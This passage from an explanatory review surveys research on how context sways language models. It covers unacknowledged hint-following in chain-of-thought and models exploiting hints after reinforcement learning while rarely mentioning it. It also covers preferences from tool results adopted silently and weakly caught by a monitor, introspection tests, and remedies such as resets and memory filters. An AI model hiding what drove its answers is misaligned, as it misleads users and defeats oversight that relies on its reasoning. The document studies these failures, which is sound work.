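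If a hint switches 100 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 40 of them, the faithfulness rate is 40%.

The method goes back to Turpin and others, who in 2023 added features to prompts, such as an expert's supposed answer. Models often followed these features without mentioning them. In 2025, Chen and others at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so length is not evidence that an explanation is complete. Chen and others also found that when reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

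Young ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions. The rates went from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to size. The type of hint also mattered. These figures combine all 12 models, with Claude Sonnet 4 judging the reasoning:

| Hint | What the prompt claimed | Switched answers | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
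| Consistency | The model chose this option in a previous conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags in the prompt give this as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automated grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unethical | Unauthorized access to the answer key revealed this option | 3,232 | 79.4% |

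The consistency hint is the most relevant to ordinary assistants because it is a claim about an earlier chat. Models acknowledged it least, but that low rate could be partly an artefact. The hint switched only 11% of answers. If adding any sentence changed 5% of answers, about a third of those changes would be to the hinted option by chance, which would account for roughly 15% of the switches. In those cases the model would have had no influence to report. *CRoS* (2026), which uses the same kind of test, reduces this problem with open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer.

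DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness rate was 74.8% in Young's test, almost double the rate Chen and others found. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the model may have changed between the tests. Faithfulness rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the hints and the judging match.

### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

Even within one study, the rate at which models acknowledge a hint depends on what counts as an acknowledgment. Suppose a prompt says that a professor suggested option B, and the model switches to B. It writes that the professor suggested B, but that careful analysis of the chemistry also leads to B. A keyword search for the professor would count this reasoning as faithful, while a judge looking for an admission that the hint was a reason for the answer would count it as unfaithful.

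Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), compares classifiers on the same 10,276 cases. Keyword matching, with a panel of three models judging unclear cases, gave an overall acknowledgment rate of 82.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave 69.7%. For the professor's hint (sycophancy), the rates were 97.3% and 53.9%, so it ranks as the most acknowledged hint under keyword matching and the panel but the second least under Sonnet. Qwen3.5-27B likewise drops from first of the 12 models to seventh.

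The stricter judge seems more accurate in the professor example. The model had chosen a different option without the hint, so it probably didn't reach B independently, although "I also arrive at B" implies that it did.

Users often see only the final answer, which is even less informative than the chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the chain of thought mentioned the hint but the final answer did not, and in another 11.8% neither did. Young found a similar gap and suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgment. That conclusion goes too far, because Young's prompt told models to select exactly one answer, and a short reply naming an option leaves little room to mention a hint.

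Anchors are a milder kind of hint. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned them more often on questions where Huang and colleagues found an anchoring effect than on questions where they didn't. But a mention alone doesn't acknowledge the anchor's influence, because a model can repeat a number from the question without detecting that it changed the estimate.

### Influences that the user didn't type

In most hint experiments, the hint is in the user's message, but agents and assistants with memory also take in emails, notes and search results. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the hint's source matters. The researchers asked 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, about matters such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The context also revealed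 something about the user, for example that they were liberal or conservative. This information appeared in either the user's message or a tool result. In some cases a summary stated it plainly, and in others the model had to infer it from raw material such as emails or browsing history.

Under this standard, which is stricter than requiring a mention, the chain of thought has to state a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference. Among answers that matched the preference, this statement appeared 8 to 77 percentage points less often in all 15 models' chains of thought when the information came from a tool than when it came from the user. It also appeared less often when the models had to infer the preference.

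What matters more to a user is how often an answer follows the preference without the reasoning saying so:

Silent adoption = share of answers that match the preference × (1 − share of those that state the decision)

If half the answers match and 40% of those don't state the decision, the silent adoption rate is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. The rate was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for information from tools, again on every model.

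Some of this gap may come from models ignoring tool results more often. Each scenario appeared with cues for both sides, so a model that ignored the cues and always picked a side would match the preference half the time by coincidence, and would have no influence to report. Across all the models, between 43% and 58% of answers matched. Gema and colleagues excluded cases where the model took a firm position without any cue, but a model could still lean one way and express it more firmly on another run. The evidence consistently shows that models say less about tool results, but it is less certain how much those results influence answers without the model saying so.

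Reading the model's reasoning also helped an outside monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, very little. The monitor scored transcripts for signs of tailoring, and it scored a tailored answer higher than an untailored one 71% to 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. Access to the reasoning raised this rate by one or two percentage points when the information was in the user's message, and did not detectably raise it when the information came from a tool.

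### Does silence about a hint mean the reasoning is unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava think that hint experiments count incomplete accounts as unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over many parallel steps, and any readable summary must omit most of it. They reproduced the usual result on three small models, with at least 80% of switched answers counted as unfaithful, then examined those cases in other ways.

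In one test, Zaman and Srivastava generated up to 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one in a batch of k mentions the hint. For Google's Gemma-3-4B and a professor's hint, this chance reached almost 90% with 16 responses. They take the rise as a sign that the model's reasoning often involves the hint even when the text doesn't show it. But the chance must rise with k whenever some but not all responses mention the hint. If each response independently mentioned the professor 13% of the time, 16 responses would include at least one mention 89% of the time. A user normally reads only one response, which at that rate would leave out the professor 87% of the time.

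Their mediation analysis is more persuasive. Let x be the question and c the reasoning the model wrote for it, and let x_h and c_h be the question with the hint and the reasoning it led to. With p as the probability of the hinted option, they computed two averages:

Indirect effect = average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

Direct effect = average of p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

The indirect effect is the change in the probability of the hinted option when the model is given the reasoning it wrote under the hint, but not the hint itself. If that probability rises from 10% to 35%, the indirect effect is 25 percentage points. For the professor's hint, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, although none of the reasoning mentioned the hint. The reasoning therefore helped determine the answer, rather than only justifying one that was already settled.

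But reasoning can help produce an answer and still mislead the reader about where the answer came from. In Claude's cosine example, the 0.8 leads to the final 4, so it would count toward the indirect effect, but Claude worked backward from the 4 to get the 0.8. *Thought Branches* (2025) also raises the possibility that a hint biases each step slightly, changing the conclusion without making any one sentence look wrong.

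Some influences are too obvious or too harmless to mention. A vegetarian who gets a vegetarian recipe doesn't need to be told why. Models may already disclose harmful influences more often than harmless ones. Young cites work by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

This defence works only if the reader can see the influence and the influence doesn't change how much they should trust the answer. Neither condition holds when a hint turns a correct answer into a wrong one, unless the reader wrote the hint. The defence also fits badly with the results of Gema and colleagues. If models left out only what was obvious, they should say more about an email that a tool retrieved than about something the user has just typed, but they say less about the email.

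### What a model's activations reveal

Researchers can avoid having to interpret a model's words by examining its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, trained probes, small programs that make predictions from these activations. They used three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and excluded reasoning that mentioned the hint.

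A probe applied before the model wrote any reasoning predicted whether it would switch to the hinted answer about as well as GPT-5 nano did after reading the whole chain of thought. A probe applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano. In the Qwen and Gemma models, another probe identified the hinted option at the end of the reasoning with over 86% accuracy.

A probe could predict the switches even if the model hasn't decided on its answer before it starts to reason. Models are probably more likely to follow a hint when they are unsure, so a probe that detected uncertainty would predict many of the switches. The hinted option was also recoverable from the activations when the model rejected it, so its presence there doesn't prove that the model used it. Mirtaheri and Belkin do show that the written reasoning leaves out information about the hint that is still present in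 the model's activations.

Larger models also do useful computation that they don't write out. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that meaningless filler tokens raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.8% to 57.0% on one task and from 71.8% to 81.8% on another. The filler gives the model more steps of computation but doesn't show what happens in them, so a chain of thought can be accurate but incomplete.

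### Can a model recognize words it didn't choose?

A model might be able to report more about its own processing than it does unprompted. Lindsey tested one form of this ability in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He gave Claude a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, then replaced its reply with a random word, such as "bread". When he asked whether Claude had meant to say that word or had said it by accident, Claude typically said it had not meant to.

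The model could have done this just by rereading the conversation and noticing that "bread" didn't fit. To test this, Lindsey went back to the point where Claude was reading the sentence and added the activation pattern for "bread", as if the model had already been thinking of the word. Claude Opus 4.1 then became more likely to claim that it had meant to say "bread", and it made up a reason for thinking of it.

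The controls make rereading an unlikely explanation. The text was the same in every condition, and neither adding the pattern for another word nor adding the "bread" pattern after the planted reply had the same effect. So when Claude judges whether it meant a word, it seems to draw partly on its internal state from before the word appeared. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly, but many other models showed it too. The measure was generous in counting Claude as accepting a word even if it first claimed the word and then backed down.

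Later work has mostly repeated a related test, in which the model has to detect a concept planted in its activations. *Latent Introspection* (2026) puts the original detection rate for Opus 4 and 4.1 at about 20% and reproduces the effect in open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a model that, after special training, detected up to 95.5% of planted concepts with no false alarms but named the right concept only 71.2% of the time. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) questions whether detection is self-knowledge, since a model could report that something is odd because it is sensitive to any irregularity in its processing, without representing its own state as such.

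The same doubt applies to the planted word, since Claude may only be checking whether the word matches what came before. That check is useful, but it isn't enough for a user to detect context nudging. If sailing talk has already activated nautical ideas when the bakery request arrives, "The Salty Anchor" will closely match the model's earlier state. If asked whether it meant to suggest that name, the model could truthfully answer yes, but it would still have no reliable way to identify the sailing holiday as the cause. Its explanation could be as much an invention as the one it gave for "bread".

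## What reduces unwanted context effects, and what does it cost?

The surest way to prevent unwanted context effects is to keep the text that causes them out of the context window. Other remedies act while the model processes the text, or change the model in training. Instructing the model to discount the text is a weak safeguard, because a model can't reliably identify which earlier text changed its answer. Nearly all remedies lose some of the benefit of context, so comparing them means weighing the harm each removes against the benefit it loses.

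### Starting again

Nam and colleagues describe a frustration that many users will recognize: a chatbot keeps proposing the same failed fix for a bug, and a new session immediately produces one that works. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) tested how much of a conversation has to go. A simulated user repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, for example that toads are not frogs. The experiment then tried several ways of undoing the pressure. A method succeeded if the model's answers closely matched a clean-slate run on five measures, including accuracy and the probability of the user's wrong answer. Seven small open models and two sets of 500 questions gave 14 combinations:

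| Method | Successes out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Delete the conversation, or cut every turn with pressure | 14 |
| Rebuild the facts of the task | 12 |
| Replace the conversation with a neutral summary | 11 |
| Keep the conversation and add a retraction, a system instruction or a self-check | 2 or 3 |

Deleting the insistent turns was almost certain to work, because the remaining prompt is very similar to the baseline. The results for summaries and rebuilt facts are more useful, because they suggest that a short, neutral account can preserve the task while removing most of the pressure. Deleting only some of the insistent turns helped, but the models returned to the baseline only when all of them were deleted.

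A fresh session loses the user's requirements, the decisions made so far and the record of what has failed, so the model may repeat a failed fix. The user can restore much of this with an opening message that lists the requirements and the confirmed facts. Writing "the date format is not the cause" is probably better than pasting in the failed solution, because it tells the model what was ruled out without repeating the argument that might mislead it.

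When facts change, software could similarly keep a snapshot of the current values and give the agent that instead of a log of updates. *When Context Changes* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes answered with an outdated value after a series of updates, even when they had finished reasoning. They answered every matching question correctly when given only a snapshot. Without the log, however, the agent could not explain or undo a change.

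Developers can also give separate tasks separate contexts. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes reviewing work in a different session from the one that produced it, because the first output anchors the model's later judgements. Nothing in the reviewing session reveals that the same model wrote the work. But the reviewer may treat a choice the user requested as an error unless it also receives the request.

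### Filtering memories

A memory system could leave out any memory that isn't similar enough in meaning to the question. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test used 200 cases in which memories from one part of a user's life might leak into an answer about another, and 100 in which a memory would help. A similarity threshold cut the average leakage rate from 56.2% to 24.4%, but it raised the rate at which the models failed to use a helpful memory from 23.3% to 71.3%.

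That threshold does no better than switching memory off at random. If an assistant without memory never leaks and never uses a helpful memory, switching memory off for a random 57% of requests would cut leakage to the same 24%, and the assistant would fail to use helpful memories in about 67% of cases. A different threshold might do better, but similarity is a poor guide to relevance, as the baiting questions in OP-Bench showed and *Beyond Similarity* (2026) also argues. A threshold can also exclude essential memories. For example, a memory of a user's peanut allergy may have low similarity to a request for a quick dinner.

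Hannoon and colleagues had more success when they kept all the memories and had a second model sort them under headings such as "Health" and "Schedule", adding new headings where needed. Leakage fell by an average of 8.8 percentage points, and in DeepSeek-V3.2 it fell from 69% to 55%. Failures to use helpful memories also fell slightly, from 23.3% to 20.7%. But the remedy is weak, and it hardly affected sycophancy, where the failure rate stayed around 95%.

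A model can also judge relevance by reading the memories. Hu and colleagues tested five existing methods of this kind on OP-Bench. In the most effective method overall, a model sees several worked examples of sorting relevant memories from irrelevant ones, reasons about the new question, and passes on only the memories it judges relevant. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini. The first pair of columns shows how well replies to unrelated questions avoided personal details, and the second pair shows scores for answers to LoCoMo's questions about past conversations.

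| Memory system | Avoids personal details: unfiltered | Filtered | Recall: unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 48.2 | 88.7 | 6.1 | 16.0 |
| MemU | 38.0 | 79.5 | 56.8 | 53.6 |
| MemOS | 44.6 | 79.8 | 77.9 | 69.4 |
| RAG | 77.6 | 74.6 | 48.7 | 44.3 |

(The paper gives two unfiltered scores for MemOS on unrelated questions, 42.7 in its main results and 44.6 here.)

For the three more elaborate systems, the filter offers a much better trade-off than the similarity threshold. It was less effective on baiting questions, where MemU's score rose only from 37 to 50, and it barely reduced the tendency to "remember" things that never happened. When a user named John asked what matters most for job satisfaction, the filter kept all four memories about his new job. No method brought the overall score close to the level without memory.

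The small loss of recall may also understate how often filters discard useful memories. LoCoMo's questions are directly about past conversations, so the relevant memories are easy to recognize. A filter could do well on them and still discard a memory of the user's peanut allergy when the user asks for dinner ideas. Filtering also takes time. The worked-examples method added about 3.2 seconds to a reply that took 3.1 seconds to generate, and the other methods added between 1 and 4 seconds.

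### Telling the model to ignore something

Asking a model to disregard earlier text takes almost no effort, but the results are unreliable. When asked to ignore the user's claims, Mistral-7B still gave the wrong answer a probability 66 percentage points above its clean-slate level on the harder of Shnaidman's two question sets. For Qwen2.5-14B, the gap was 27 points on that set but small on the other. Both models are small and old, and such instructions sometimes work well. For example, a Gemini model mentioned earlier largely stopped following its context when prompted to rely on its own knowledge.

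*Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that irrelevant context shortens a model's reasoning, and that prompting the model to reason more thoroughly was not enough to counteract this. Even without irrelevant context, that prompt made the reasoning only 10% to 15% longer.

When Shnaidman added trusted evidence about the question but kept the whole conversation, including its false claims, the models' average accuracy rose from 36.8% to 92.9%. The evidence came from the benchmark, so a real search would rarely be as helpful.

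### Cleaning up a wrong draft

Cheng and colleagues tested two ways of repairing a wrong draft before the model uses it. In Revise, the model rewrites the draft and then solves the problem with the rewritten version in its context. In Filter, the model writes a plan without seeing the draft, then picks out the steps of the draft that are correct and fit the plan, and solves the problem with only those steps.

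In the next table, the baseline for both methods is a wrong draft with no instruction to check it, because the final step of each method also omits that instruction.

| Model and task | No draft | Wrong draft | Revise | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, HMMT 2025 | 58.6% | 42.3% | 62.2% | 45.8% |
| Nemotron-32B, HMMT 2025 | 80.4% | 67.6% | 74.4% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 49.7% | 40.8% | 48.8% | 43.2% |
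| gpt-oss-20b, science | 47.0% | 26.7% | 33.3% | 43.7% |
| Nemotron-32B, science | 66.8% | 39.4% | 48.2% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, science | 57.6% | 22.7% | 27.0% | 58.4% |

Filter did much better than Revise on the science questions, perhaps because Filter's plan doesn't depend on the draft, while Revise starts from the draft's flawed argument. Across six models and eight tasks, Filter matched or beat the score with no draft in 19 of 48 cases, and Revise did so in 13.

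Both methods at least double the computation, because Revise needs two calls to the model and Filter needs three. With the same computation, a developer could hide the draft, run two or three clean-slate attempts and choose among them. The scores above the clean-slate level may therefore come from the extra attempts. Every draft in this test was wrong, so the published results can't show how well Filter preserves a correct one.

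### Turning the context down

Context Steering, the method that He and colleagues illustrated with a toddler and a physics professor, doesn't edit the text at all. At each step, the model scores every possible next token twice, once with the context and once without. Let P be the request, C the context, x a possible next token and L the model's score for it, on a logarithmic scale. The influence of the context is

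F(x) = L(x | C, P) − L(x | P)

and the steered score is

S(x) = L(x | C, P) + λF(x) = (1 + λ) · L(x | C, P) − λ · L(x | P)

The developer chooses λ. A value of 0 leaves the context as it is, −1 removes its influence, and positive values amplify it.

Suppose that the next word of a bakery's name can only be "Anchor" or "Crust". Without the sailing talk, "Anchor" has a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. With the sailing talk it has 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. Because the scores are logarithms, the formula multiplies powers of the odds:

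steered odds = (odds with context)^(1 + λ) / (odds without context)^λ

| λ | Odds of "Anchor" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| −0.5 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% |

The second calculation can up to double the amount of computing, although it is shorter than the first because it leaves out the context. The developer also needs access to the model's scores. Partial steering can leave some of the context's influence in place. If λ is −0.5 and the model has already written "The Salty", both calculations for the next word include "The Salty", so even the one without the sailing talk makes "Anchor" more likely.

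In a study, 15 participants rated Llama-2's film descriptions as more personalized when λ was higher. This shows that λ controls personalization, but not that the replies were better. At λ = 3, a request about *Blade Runner 2049* from someone who likes comedies produced a section on "Replicant humor". Very low values also cause problems. At λ = −3, when the user mentioned a D in elementary-school science, the model wrongly called Newton's second law "the law of torque".

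The main limitation is that a single λ applies to everything in C. If C contains both the sailing holiday and the bakery's address, reducing the influence of one also reduces that of the other. The developer can put only the sailing talk in C, but someone must first identify it as unwanted, and then deleting it would be simpler. Switching off entrainment heads avoids this choice, but it recovered little of the accuracy lost to irrelevant sentences.

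### Training a model to start over

Cheng and colleagues also trained gpt-oss-20b to switch to a fresh solution when it finds an error in a draft. They built 80,000 examples, half with a correct draft and half with a wrong one. When the draft is wrong, the reasoning identifies the error and then continues with a solution the model had written without seeing the draft. When the draft is correct, the reasoning confirms it and reuses its answer.

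| Problem set | No draft, untrained | Wrong draft: untrained | Trained | Correct draft: untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 51.9% | 17.5% | 40.6% | 73.1% | 50.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% | 73.6% | 49.0% |
| HMMT 2024 | 40.2% | 13.3% | 19.2% | 70.3% | 44.9% |
| HMMT 2025 | 58.6% | 20.5% | 27.8% | 76.8% | 49.1% |

The large gain on AIME 2024 comes from only ten problems. Across all 60 problems, training recovered about a quarter of the accuracy lost to wrong drafts. Leaving out the instruction to check the draft gave higher scores than training did on all four sets. Reinforcement learning on the same problems, with a reward only for a correct final answer, raised the original scores by two to five points.

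The training hurt performance when the draft was correct. Before training, a correct draft added between 18 and 30 points to the clean-slate score. After training, the model with a correct draft scored below the untrained model's clean-slate level on three of the four sets, even though half of the training examples had taught it to reuse correct drafts. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model may have become too quick to discard useful material, or may spend too much effort on checking.

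Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often drafts are right. Let q be the share of correct drafts. On AIME 2024, the expected scores in per cent are

Untrained = 73.1q + 17.5(1 − q)

Trained = 50.6q + 40.6(1 − q)

The two are equal when q is about 0.51, so training helps only if more than about half of the drafts are wrong. This threshold rises to about four in five on the two HMMT sets and more than nine in ten on AIME 2025.

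Hiding the draft gives 51.9% on AIME 2024 regardless of q, the share of drafts that are correct. That is better than the trained model does even when every draft is correct. Showing the draft to the untrained model works better than hiding it once q exceeds about 0.62. On all four sets, at least one of these two options beats the trained model at every value of q. Fallback training therefore makes most sense where nobody can remove the error, for example when it occurs midway through the model's own reasoning.

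### Training with planted errors

Nam and colleagues put wrong answers into the training prompts, either as the user's suggestion or as the assistant's earlier reply, and used reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers. They trained three small models on science questions or on questions about what other people believe and intend, and also tested them on other benchmarks. Compared with the same training without planted errors, accuracy was a relative 43% higher when the conversation contained the assistant's errors and 60% higher when it contained the user's.

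The gains varied widely. Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the three models on the science and general-knowledge tests, gained about 21 percentage points on social reasoning with a user's error in the context, but lost about one point on logical reasoning. The training also didn't reliably help models correct their own mistakes over several attempts. Nam and colleagues explain that it teaches a model to keep its existing ability when it sees an error, so it doesn't help with problems the model can't solve.

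The main results cover only conversations that contain an error, so they don't show how the trained models respond to a correct suggestion. If every suggestion in training is wrong, a model could learn to rule out whatever the user proposes. On a question with four options, that habit alone would raise a guess's chance of being right from 25% to 33%, but it would make the model answer incorrectly whenever the user was right.

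### What selective use would require

A model that ignored its context entirely would be unaffected by wrong drafts and stray remarks, but it would be useless, because the request is also part of the context.

To use context selectively, a model has to judge each piece of text against the current request and limit its influence accordingly. It has to work out what the text is about, whether its source is reliable and whether later text has replaced it. It then has to act on that judgement, and many models fail to do so after correctly rejecting a draft.

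The most promising result comes from *When Context Changes*, which also tested an intervention inside the model that changes how it selects between old and current values. Adjusting the intervention for each input corrected most of the outdated answers and preserved nearly all the correct ones. A fixed setting, such as one value of λ, can't adapt to each input. But the benchmark labels which value is current, and this is seldom so clear in ordinary conversations.

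With personal memories, there is often no correct answer to train on, so *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collects users' preferences between replies that use the same memories in different ways. It then tries to learn from these preferences how memory should shape a reply. This could capture distinctions that a similarity score misses. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) gives the example of a hotel recommendation that shouldn't mention the user's past interest in cosmetic facial surgery.

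Tests of whether an assistant avoids using irrelevant memories also need to include requests where a memory is essential. Hu and colleagues treat the score without memory as the upper limit for their remedies, but an assistant could reach that limit by ignoring every memory, including essential ones such as the user's peanut allergy.
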